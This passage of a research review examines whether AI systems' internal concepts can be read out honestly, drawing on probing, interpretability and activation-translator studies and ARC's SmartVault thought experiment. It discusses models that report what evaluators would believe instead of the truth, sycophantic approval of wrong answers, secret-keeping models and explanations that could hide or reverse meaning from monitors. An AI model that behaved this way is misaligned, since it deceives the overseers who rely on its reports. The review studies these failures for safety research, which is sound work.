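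Perfect condensation requires every observation to reveal all the latent variables that contribute to it. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a weaker version, in which it takes a sufficiently large group of observations to reveal a latent variable. In Eisenstat's example, the latent variables are the unknown biases of many dice, and each observation might be the sum of rolls from two different dice. No single sum reveals either bias, but a large collection of sums can. If the concepts are also well separated, meaning that no two within each system contribute to nearly the same observations, the two systems' concepts should match one to one. Without that separation, each concept in one system still corresponds to a small group of concepts in the other.

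Eisenstat gives the example of a random walk, a sequence in which each value is the previous one plus or minus a fixed step. One person might summarize it by its values at certain times, and another by its values at different times. Neither set contains the other, but a few values from one set give a good estimate of each value in the other. A dictionary between the two people would have to translate groups of concepts, and no single concept would have an exact equivalent.

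The theory does not yet cover many ordinary scenes. In a picture of a tree, one variable might give the tree's rough position and another the shape of a branch. If most of the tree is out of sight, the branch's shape may help locate the rest, so the two concepts are not well separated. Eisenstat would like better results for cases like this and calls his dice example somewhat artificial. The theory also does not account for the computation a clerk needs to make sense of the notebooks.

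### A translation that exists may be long or hard to find

Both theories give conditions under which one model's concept is a function of another model's variables, but neither limits the length of that function or provides a way to find it. Suppose a person's concept has a million possible values, and an AI stores the same values under code numbers in a random order. The person's concept is an exact function of the AI's variable, but writing that function down takes about 18.5 million bits. A simplicity prior might favour a much shorter function that is right only in the cases people have labelled.

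If the AI instead produces its code numbers using a good cipher with a 256-bit key, the correspondence has a short description, but finding the key could be impractical, as with Hubinger's one-way functions. Nothing in training would specifically favour either of these codes, but they show that whether c exists, how long it is and how hard it is to find are separate questions.

Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit, noting that agents who share natural latents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. But they also give reasons to expect this to be manageable in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Modern neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognize, and separately trained networks often develop similar representations. Limited capacity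 should somewhat favour storing a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that explains what a system's observations have in common. This is good evidence for everyday concepts, but weaker evidence for the concepts an AI would need to plan or detect an attack that people can't understand.

### Do language models recover the concepts behind text?

Researchers have also studied whether training must lead a model to the variables that generated its data. Statisticians call those variables identifiable if enough data would determine them, apart from harmless changes such as renaming. For example, *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, 2025) shows that hidden concepts are identifiable without assumptions about their type if they vary enough between classes of data. When the classes vary too little to identify every concept, comparing some of the classes can still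 identify a few concepts.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, apply this approach to language models. They assume that a set of discrete human concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both a passage of text, x, and the word that follows it. A model trained to predict the next word turns the passage into a list of numbers, f(x). Their theorem says that, approximately,

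f(x) = A × [log p(cᵢ | x)] + b,

where each cᵢ is one possible combination of concept values, p(cᵢ | x) is its probability given the passage, and A and b do not depend on x. In other words, the model's internal numbers are weighted sums of the log-probabilities of the concepts. This could explain why a simple linear probe can often read a concept from a model's activity, and why adding a fixed vector to the activity can change the topic or tone of its output.

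For the result to hold, the model must have learned the true probabilities of the next word, and its vocabulary must be varied enough. The passage and the next word together must also almost determine the concepts, and the likely concepts must not change too sharply from one next word to another. Liu and colleagues report that tests on simulated data and on three families of language models agree with the theorem.

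Being able to write f(x) in terms of the concepts doesn't mean we can recover the concepts from f(x). Twenty yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 combinations, while a model might represent a passage with only 4,096 numbers, so A generally loses information. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) derives a simpler formula in which f(x) is a mixture of the log-probabilities of individual concepts, so 20 yes-or-no concepts would need only 40 terms. The derivation assumes that the passage alone almost determines every concept.

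That assumption excludes the cases that matter most for ontology identification, where what people see leaves the truth uncertain. Even without the assumption, the formula contains p(cᵢ | x), the probability of a concept given the text, which resembles the inference behind c*. When someone writes that the diamond is safe, their belief helps generate the next word, and the diamond affects that word only through that belief. A model could therefore predict the text perfectly by recovering the writer's belief.

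Liu and colleagues regard their theorem as evidence that language models capture the essential factors that generate text. The theorem supports the claim that if a human concept shapes the text and the other conditions hold, a trained model's activity should depend on that concept in a simple way. This is useful, but it does not establish the stronger claim that these models learn the human picture of the world, because the theorem assumes that human concepts generate the data.

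### Concepts that people do not have yet

A system that never learns from human text is less likely to share human concepts. Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. In a 2025 PNAS study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched its network for concepts that people might not have but might be able to learn.

They represented each concept as a direction in the network's activity. To find one, they looked for a direction that separated AlphaZero's preferred continuations from worse ones. They kept only concepts that seemed new when they compared the network's activity on its own games with its activity on human games. They also required each concept to be teachable, meaning that a weaker network had to get better at choosing AlphaZero's moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept.

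Four leading grandmasters then solved positions without help, studied AlphaZero's choices, and solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The players learned the concepts from examples and extended their own models, so nobody had to translate the concepts into existing chess terms.

Four players are too few to show how reliably this works, and choosing AlphaZero's moves more often does not prove that a player has learned the same concept AlphaZero uses. The researchers also removed the concepts that another network could not learn, so the results do not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. Chess makes this kind of teaching easier, because a player can test an unfamiliar idea by playing out the moves. Someone learning a new concept from the SmartVault's predictor would have no such test if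 the concept described a way to fool every sensor.

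## Which concept a network learns from human labels: experiments

A shorter description makes the human simulator more likely to be learned only if training favours short descriptions. Gradient descent does not measure description length, so any preference for simple functions must come from how parameters produce behaviour or from the order in which training finds solutions.

### Do networks favour simple functions?

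Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on small functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They gave a ten-layer network random parameters 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. To measure a function's complexity, K, they wrote out its 128 answers as a string and compressed it. A function's probability fell exponentially with its complexity, roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, the form of the standard simplicity prior.

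How fast the probability falls with complexity also matters. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions, so if it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel and the network is about equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one. If the probability fell by a factor of only 2⁰·⁹ per bit, functions 100 bits more complex would together be about 1,000 times as likely. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by drawing the random parameters from a wider range. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but there were so many complex functions that the network nearly always produced one of them. When they trained networks with the stronger and weaker biases on 64 of the 128 inputs, the one with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64 if the correct function was simple.

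Because random sampling differs from training, they also checked which functions gradient descent found. They predicted the main trends in 1,000 training runs by combining the probabilities from random sampling with a measure of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. Networks trained on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs behaved similarly.

This is good evidence for a simplicity prior in small networks, but it does not settle how such a network would treat c and c*. The compressor measures how repetitive a list of answers is, but a function with a short program can produce a list that looks random. The formula also gives only an upper limit on a function's probability, so it implies that complex functions are rare but not that every simple function is common. Mingard and colleagues add that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further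 biases that the training algorithm introduces.

Studies of transformers, the networks behind current language models, use several other measures of simplicity. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses sensitivity, or how readily a function's output changes when one input changes. It reports that transformers tend to learn simpler functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network, without any explicit penalty on complexity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) also describes work in which transformers learned the shortest RASP program that fit the data. RASP is a language designed to express what transformers compute.

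These measures can rate the same function differently. "Is the number of ones odd?" is a very short description, but changing any single input changes the answer, so the function is as sensitive as possible. A network biased against sensitive functions would therefore tend to avoid this one despite its short description. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) recounts that researchers have constructed noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn because their bias toward simple functions is so strong. The paper also mentions networks with specialised activation functions that favour complex functions, so the bias is partly a design choice.

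### Short descriptions, small weights and limited computation

Trainers often penalize the size of a network's weights and treat this as a penalty on complexity. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) shows that size and complexity can be very different. A weight of 0.02234 is smaller than a weight of 0.1, but it takes more bits to write down, because as a fraction it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. In principle, a network could store a huge amount of information in the digits of one small weight.

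To compare description length with the two usual penalties on weight size, the researchers began with networks that already solved a task perfectly. One task was to predict the next symbol in strings of correctly matched parentheses, and the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. A search procedure then changed the network at random and kept the changes that improved its score. When the score included description length, the search ended with another network of 113 bits, whose test score was within 0.1% of the best possible. With the usual penalties, it ended with networks of 753 and 1,140 bits, whose test scores were 7.5% and 10.7% worse than the best possible. Gradient descent with the usual penalties also moved away from perfect solutions. The researchers couldn't run gradient descent with the description-length penalty, because that penalty jumps as weights change and so provides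 no slope to follow.

A short description isn't always the right one. On a small fragment of English, a description-length penalty reduced a hand-built network from 870 bits to 414, but the smaller network did 2% worse than the original on new sentences.

So even if c* has the shorter description, a penalty on weight size would not necessarily favour it. A standard transformer's design also limits computation, because it does a fixed number of steps for each word it reads or writes, whatever the question. A mapping that fits within those steps incurs no penalty for using them, but one that needs a long search, like the short program that finds a glider, does not fit. The same limit restricts how carefully a human simulator can reason about what a person would believe.

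### How the amount of data changes the choice

The preference for simple functions also competes with the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model a network as choosing the function that minimizes

bits to describe the function + N × extra bits per label,

where N is the number of training examples and the second term measures how much worse the function predicts the labels than the best possible predictor. With few examples, the learner prefers a simple function that is only roughly right. As N grows, a more complex function becomes worthwhile if it predicts better.

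The experiments trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. Each image also had a small watermark from a bank of random patterns, which could give more information about the label, but only if the network had memorized the bank. The networks switched clues in the order the formula predicted. More data therefore helped when it made the network switch from colour to shape, but could do harm when it led the network to memorize watermarks.

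If the labels contain no mistakes, the second term of the formula is the same for both reporters, and more data of the same kind won't change the choice. The amount of data matters if the labels contain systematic mistakes, because these favour the human simulator. Suppose the simulator's description is 10,000 bits longer than the direct translator's, but it saves an average of 0.01 bits per label. The formula then favours the translator up to a million labels and the simulator after that.

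Marty and colleagues note that the first term depends on what the learner already knows. For a reporter that starts from a trained language model, only the description of what must be added to that model counts, and this could be much shorter than a description from scratch. Experiments on language models are therefore more informative about which concept a reporter learns than experiments on small networks that start from random weights.

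### Probes trained without labels

Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in 2022, partly to avoid learning the mistakes in human labels. The method trains a probe to give confident, opposite scores to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that many properties other than truth can produce such scores. A probe can satisfy the condition perfectly by using any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions a banana. It scores the "yes" version 1 and the "no" version 0 when the property holds, and reverses the scores when it doesn't.

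The property the search finds then depends on what is prominent in the network. The 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues confirmed that this problem still occurs in practice and also affects newer unsupervised methods.

Another weakness of the search is that it doesn't determine which end of a direction means "true", so researchers usually decide this with a few labelled examples. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, mention Fabien Roger's finding that some probes with random weights score well once someone has made this choice. They therefore compared their own probes with ten million random ones, and found that random directions that separate true from false reasonably well are somewhat common. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn of a similar problem beyond probes: several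 popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to find responses to human emotions in a dead fish, because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction.

### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For example, when the prompt contained Bob, a model learned to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers took eight models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters and trained each separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, producing 96 quirky models.

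The researchers then trained probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and applied them to prompts that mentioned Bob. The correct answer is the same as the answer the model is about to give on Alice's prompts but not on Bob's, so a probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn to predict either. Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while probes on later layers were less predictable. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between an untruthful predictor and a truthful one.

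A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. The table gives the share of the gap each method recovered and the accuracy this implies. An accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0.79 means a true statement scores higher than a false one 79% of the time.

| Probe | Trained on | Gap recovered | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, comparing "true" and "false" versions | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
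| Contrast-consistent search | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| Contrast-consistent search | All questions | 15% | 0.58 |

The last row shows the method used as intended, on everything at once, where it did little better than guessing. Labels on cases people trust helped much more. Even the best of these probes made many mistakes, although the network contained the information they needed. We know this because a probe trained with the right answers to Bob's questions recovered 98% of the gap.

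This is encouraging for the intended mapping, because a network trained to say something false still represented the truth in a form a simple probe could read. But the experiment compares the truth with "what this model will say", which is not quite the same as the labeller's beliefs. Alice's prompts include sums that Bob would get wrong, so their labels already rule out Bob's rule, whereas the training labels in the SmartVault would fit both the truth and what the labeller believes.

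The 2023 benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering are closer to that situation. A model learns to predict several measurements of an outcome, and the researchers train a probe only on cases where the measurements are trustworthy. In those cases, the outcome happens exactly when the sensors report it, so the labels don't distinguish the outcome from the report. But Mallen and colleagues point out that nobody had trained those models on the true outcome. If a probe fails, it might be because it learned the wrong concept or because the model never represented the right one.

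Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's prompts without any examples of them, by checking whether probe scores across all layers differed from those for Alice's easy questions. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an accuracy of 0.95 on the same scale, though a detector could partly do so by noticing the different name. The result looks less general after Johnston and colleagues' 2025 tests on models of the same type, in which no detector they tried worked on every model and task.

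### Learning from a worse teacher

In another 2023 study, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models corrected some of their teachers' mistakes instead of copying them all. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* takes this as support for the hope that truth can be the simplest way to fit flawed labels. It also cites the finding that strong models recovered more of the truth if they were first trained on unlabelled data about the subject. This suggests that the right concept is easier to learn when it is already prominent in the network.

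The strong models still copied some of the mistakes. These are probably the ones that a simple rule predicts, such as "agree with the user", because such a rule fits many labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* aims to remove these mistakes too by describing the evaluator to the model.

Its first experiment used political writing. The researchers generated 3,240 pairs of prompts on opposite sides of an issue, and responses with one of four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these responses, with a label before each prompt describing the response's slant. They then tested the model on 1,350 new pairs, using a label that had not appeared in training and described an evaluator who treats all sides with equal rigour. Another language model judged the results.

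| Training | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| No further training | 82.0% |
| Slanted responses, no labels | 49.8% |
| Slanted responses, shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Slanted responses, correct labels | 64.8% |

The correct labels therefore prevented just under half of the damage from the slanted training. The judge belonged to the same family of models as the one that wrote the training responses, so it may have favoured a familiar style. The researchers treat the result as only a rough indication. The original model was also the most even-handed, so the labels might have preserved the even-handedness it already had rather than taught it a standard beyond those in the training data.

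The second experiment is more clearly about truth. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judges whether it is correct. Half of the proposed answers are wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earns a reward of 1, while accepting it earns s, which varies between 0.5 and 1.5 and represents how easily flattery influences the evaluator. The model sees a label that gives s as a percentage between 33% and 100%. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%.

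With correct labels, average accuracy rose to 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled ones. False approvals fell from about 48% to 21.6%, apparently as a share of all answers, which would mean that the models without correct labels approved nearly every wrong sum. The averages for correct labels cover nine training runs. In six of them the model learned to follow the labels, and in the other three it still agreed as readily as the original model.

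This is a limited test of ARC's objection that a model might learn to satisfy the best evaluator in the training data and no better one. Rejecting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it when s is below 1, which is true of half the training examples, those with labels between 33% and 67%. At 0%, the model therefore only had to continue a policy of honesty that training had already rewarded at 33%. In the SmartVault, there would be no comparable reward for honesty if every evaluator in the training data believed the same hacked footage. Training without labels changed so little because accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as rejecting it.

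*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* considers whether a model might treat the final label as a clue to which real evaluator will check its answer, and then satisfy that evaluator, rather than take the label literally. The paper argues that a model unsure about its evaluator would give the label some weight, but leaves the question open. This is the central question for ontology identification, because a model that used the label to identify the real evaluator would be a human simulator with an extra input.

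### How directly neurons represent concepts

All these experiments assume that the right concept is reasonably easy to find inside the network. If it is, the direct mapping may be short, which would make the argument that simplicity favours the human simulator much weaker.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition is mostly the wrong explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across many neurons. This had been the leading explanation, and for years researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to look for concepts. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, examined the language model Qwen3-32B and treated each neuron's positive and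 negative activations separately. They estimated that about 90% of these "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Many responses that seemed unrelated had developed from one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what counts as a single function.

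A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures how much a short description of a neuron captures. The descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage when the alternative was random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activity simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair.

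Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to study what a neuron adds to the model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its effect is easy to describe, but the description is about a word. A neuron that makes "diamond" more likely could similarly help predict what someone will write without representing whether a diamond is there.

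### What this means for description length

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 of these neurons, so specifying one pole takes about 20 bits. If a concept depends on 20 poles, each with an 8-bit weight, its definition takes 560 bits. A probe that gives an 8-bit weight to each of the 4,096 numbers passing between the model's layers takes 32,768 bits. If neurons do correspond to concepts, definitions of familiar concepts could be much shorter than the probes researchers usually train.

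Linsefors (2026) gives a reason for the difference in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects models to compress many concepts together in the numbers passed between layers, where space is scarcer, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. Mallen and colleagues probed the numbers between layers, which may have been the harder task.

A short list of neurons may still only approximate a concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A more accurate definition takes more bits, and in the SmartVault the cases that matter are rare ones that a rough definition could miss.

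The argument for the human simulator also depends on how these lengths change as models grow. Specifying a neuron takes only about five more bits in a model with 36 times as many neurons. The definition grows quickly only if the same concept comes to depend on many more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured a related quantity in 23 open models, the number of neurons a model must keep for each word or word fragment to stay within 2.9% of its original loss. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In another family, Granite, the number rose by a factor of only 1.4.

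These figures are the best available evidence that larger models use more parts at once, as ARC's argument requires, but they do not show that any one concept needs more neurons. A larger model might instead use more concepts for each word, while the definition of each concept stays short. To settle this, researchers would need to count the neurons required to define the same concept, such as whether an object is present, to a fixed accuracy in models of increasing size.

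Readable neurons would also shorten the indirect mapping, because a reporter could more easily reuse the predictor's model of people. If some neurons represent "this person thinks the diamond is safe", specifying them takes about as long a description as specifying the ones for "the diamond is safe". The 2026 findings therefore weaken the argument that the direct translator must be enormous. But both mappings could then have short descriptions, and a small difference in length could determine which one the reporter learns. None of these studies measured that difference.

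### Concepts the experimenters already have

Researchers need to know the right answer to score a probe. Mallen and colleagues say that experiments on questions too difficult for experts are impractical, because there would be nothing to compare the results with, so they use hard questions with known answers instead. All the experiments on probes and labels described here therefore test which of two or more concepts that people already have, such as a correct sum and a sum the user believes, training maps the network onto. They would have similar results even if the network's ontology matched ours exactly.

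The work on neurons is less restricted because it starts with whatever the network has learned. But it describes neurons in ordinary language, and the models learned mainly from human text, so we should expect it to find familiar concepts. An unfamiliar concept might be among the 2–4% of poles that nobody can explain, or in the part of a neuron's behaviour that its description does not reproduce.

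It might also consist entirely of neurons that people can explain. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, most of them related to that fact in an understandable way. Suppose a predictor represents the attack on the vault's transistors with a hundred neurons, whose descriptions mention memory, repetition, timing and voltage. Each description could be accurate, yet a person who read them all might not realise that the camera was about to show a diamond that was no longer there.

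## Translating internal activity into text: reading the state or guessing from the input

Researchers can train a second language model to take in a network's activity and describe it in sentences, instead of describing neurons one at a time. This is the closest thing anyone has built to ARC's reporter. The second model can fail in a way that resembles the human simulator, by working out what text the network was reading and then answering from its own knowledge.

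### Questions about another model's activity

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer any question about activity taken from the original model. When a model reads text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or word fragment). The researchers copy some of these lists from the target model. They then write the oracle a prompt that names the layer, has a placeholder for each list and ends with a question in plain English. Early in the oracle's computation, they add each list to the oracle's own activity at the matching placeholder:

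h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Here h is the oracle's activity and v is the list from the target. The formula scales v to the same length as h. The oracle never receives the text that the target read.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some ask about a chatbot's hidden instructions, such as what tone it should use. Others turn existing datasets into yes-or-no questions, including whether a statement is true. The rest ask for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activity the oracle received. The last kind needs no labels, so any text can supply more examples. The other two need answers that researchers already know, so they cover only what people can check, like the labels in the SmartVault.

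The researchers tested the oracles on target models that had been further trained to keep secrets. Twenty of these models each hinted at a secret word without stating it. An oracle trained only on the original model named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal activity. In another test, the target followed a coded instruction in its prompt and concealed it. The oracle found the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods. This result is weaker evidence because an oracle could in principle reconstruct the prompt and decode the instruction itself. The oracles also guessed wrong quite often, since they had not been trained to express uncertainty.

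### Recovering the input

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They tested two older translators, LIT and Patchscopes. LIT is a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activity, much like an activation oracle. Patchscopes inserts the activity into a model without further training. The questions came from six sets used in earlier research and covered facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

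| What the answering model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activity (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Activity (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Only the original text and the question | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The figures are average accuracies. The model in the last row had no access to the target's activity and did at least as well as the translators, so a good score on these questions does not show that a translator extracts knowledge encoded in the target's activity.

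The researchers then trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from the activity. An ordinary Llama model given the reconstructed text and the question also had an average accuracy of 0.64. A translator could therefore succeed by recovering the input from the activity and answering from that, though the experiment can't show that it does.

To test whether the translator LIT reads the target's internal state or guesses from the input, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts that LIT had not learned. The facts came from biographies of invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes. When the attributes matched what the names suggested, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, it was right 3% of the time. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target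 had learned, so it was mostly guessing from the names. When both the names and the attributes were made up, LIT scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned them.

Training the translator on made-up people as well raised its average accuracy to about 24%. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the translator but not the target on these people. A faithful translator would have had nothing to report, yet LIT averaged about 27%. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the translator did no better when the target had been trained on these people than when it hadn't.

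Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles, using 100 invented people. The target's input was only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had not been trained on these people. On three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for a fully trained one. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Neither the input nor the oracle's knowledge contained the answers, so the improvement must have come from the target's internal activity.

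This is a good reply to the claim that translators only recover the input, but the translators still missed most of the target's knowledge. The targets gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly. The targets may account for part of the gap, because they did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased the questions as yes-or-no ones. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists input recovery as a reason oracles are hard to evaluate. It proposes, among other changes, giving the oracle activity from several layers and positions at once.

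The same confusion can arise when a language model judges how useful an explanation is. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, gave language models explanations of a classifier and asked them to predict its outputs. The classifier got half of the test cases wrong, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. With no explanations or examples, judges scored above 0.7 on several datasets. On one set of biographies, one explanation treated words such as "teeth" as signs of a dentist, while another treated words such as "professor" as signs that the person was not a dentist. Both explanations had the same average score, 0.712. The judges were mostly solving the classification task themselves, and apparently making some of the classifier's mistakes.

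### How this differs from the indirect mapping

Input recovery has much the same structure as c*. Both take something other than the relevant conclusion from the predictor's state and use another model of the world to work out an answer, but they differ in whose model they use. Suppose again that the predictor puts the probability of a theft behind a fake image at 0.9. A translator that recovers the earlier footage and the planned actions might itself estimate, say, a 0.70 probability that the diamond is there.

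| Method | What it takes from the state | What it adds | Probability that the diamond is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended mapping | The predictor's conclusions | A translation into human concepts | 0.10 |
| Indirect mapping | The forecast footage | A person's beliefs | 0.9998 |
| Input recovery | The earlier footage and planned actions | The translator's own knowledge | 0.70 |

If the aim is to learn about the diamond, input recovery is less worrying than human simulation. The translator's mistakes come from gaps in its knowledge, so a better-informed translator would make fewer, and one as capable as the predictor might detect the theft. A human simulator would keep answering 0.9998 however capable it became, because that is what the person would believe.

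Input recovery is a more serious problem if the aim is to learn about the predictor itself, for example whether it has a hidden goal. Friedl and colleagues define honesty by an agent's own beliefs. Under that definition, a translator that recovers the input could be honest while giving no information about the predictor.

A test for one failure can also miss the other. The forecast footage is not part of the predictor's input, so a human simulator may need privileged information too. If the predictor represents "this person will think the diamond is safe", a translator could read that belief correctly from the state but wrongly report it as a fact about the diamond. The experiment with invented biographies can't reveal this error, because nobody in it has a false belief for the translator to report. Testing for it requires a target that represents both the truth and someone's mistake, as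 in the experiments with probes on quirky models.

### Explanations that must reconstruct the activity

A question can prompt a translator to invent a plausible answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. A verbalizer receives a model's internal activity at one token and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens. A reconstructor receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the activity. The reconstructor has the same role as the second AI in the ELK prize proposals that rewarded useful answers.

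If h is the original activity and ĥ the reconstruction, training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of h from its mean).

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This score does not measure readability, and in some early runs it rose while the text was gibberish. The researchers therefore first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and describe what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. Training both parts on these descriptions gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 by rewarding the verbalizer for explanations that led to better reconstructions, with a penalty to keep the text readable.

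The explanations also became more informative during training, for instance about a user's occupation. Some gains were small, such as the rise in accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83% to 86% on one set of classification questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the whole input would probably do well on all these tests. The tests can therefore show that training improves the explanations, but not that they contain privileged information.

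### What a good reconstruction guarantees

A high score means that this particular reconstructor can use the explanation to narrow down the activity, but the explanation may still be false. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this distinction between identifying a state and describing it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

Suppose the verbalizer writes "the diamond is gone" whenever the predictor represents a safe diamond, and "the diamond is safe" whenever it represents a theft. A reconstructor that has learned the same reversed code can recover the activity perfectly, but a person who reads the explanations will be wrong every time about what the predictor represents.

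Starting from ordinary descriptions makes such a reversal less likely, because the reconstructor starts with the usual meanings of words. But training may not correct poor initial descriptions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner changed only the initial descriptions. An autoencoder that started with implausible claims ended with a score of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the standard version, so the score provides almost no evidence about which set of claims to believe. Much of the case for believing the standard explanations must rest on the initial descriptions, which were one model's guesses, based on the input, about what another model might be thinking.

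The score can also stay high when the explanations omit something rare but important. Suppose thieves hack the cameras in one case out of 5,000, and each hack shifts the predictor's activity by as much as it typically differs from its mean. Leaving hacking out of every explanation would lower the score by only about 0.0002.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for messages hidden in the wording by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying much on exact phrasing. These tests would not detect the reversed code about the diamond, however, because a faithful paraphrase such as "the gem has been stolen" would still stand for a safe diamond.

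A better check is to edit an explanation and see how the target model behaves. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot, the explanation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's real activity. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. If "rabbit" had been an arbitrary code for something else, this edit should not have had that effect. In a second test, changing "reward" to "penalty" in explanations about even numbers made the model choose odd numbers more often. These tests support reading the edited words in their ordinary sense, but they don't show that everything else in the explanations can be read that way.

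### False details

Much of the explanations' content is false. When the input was a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad claims about the subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims were also more often right when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims.

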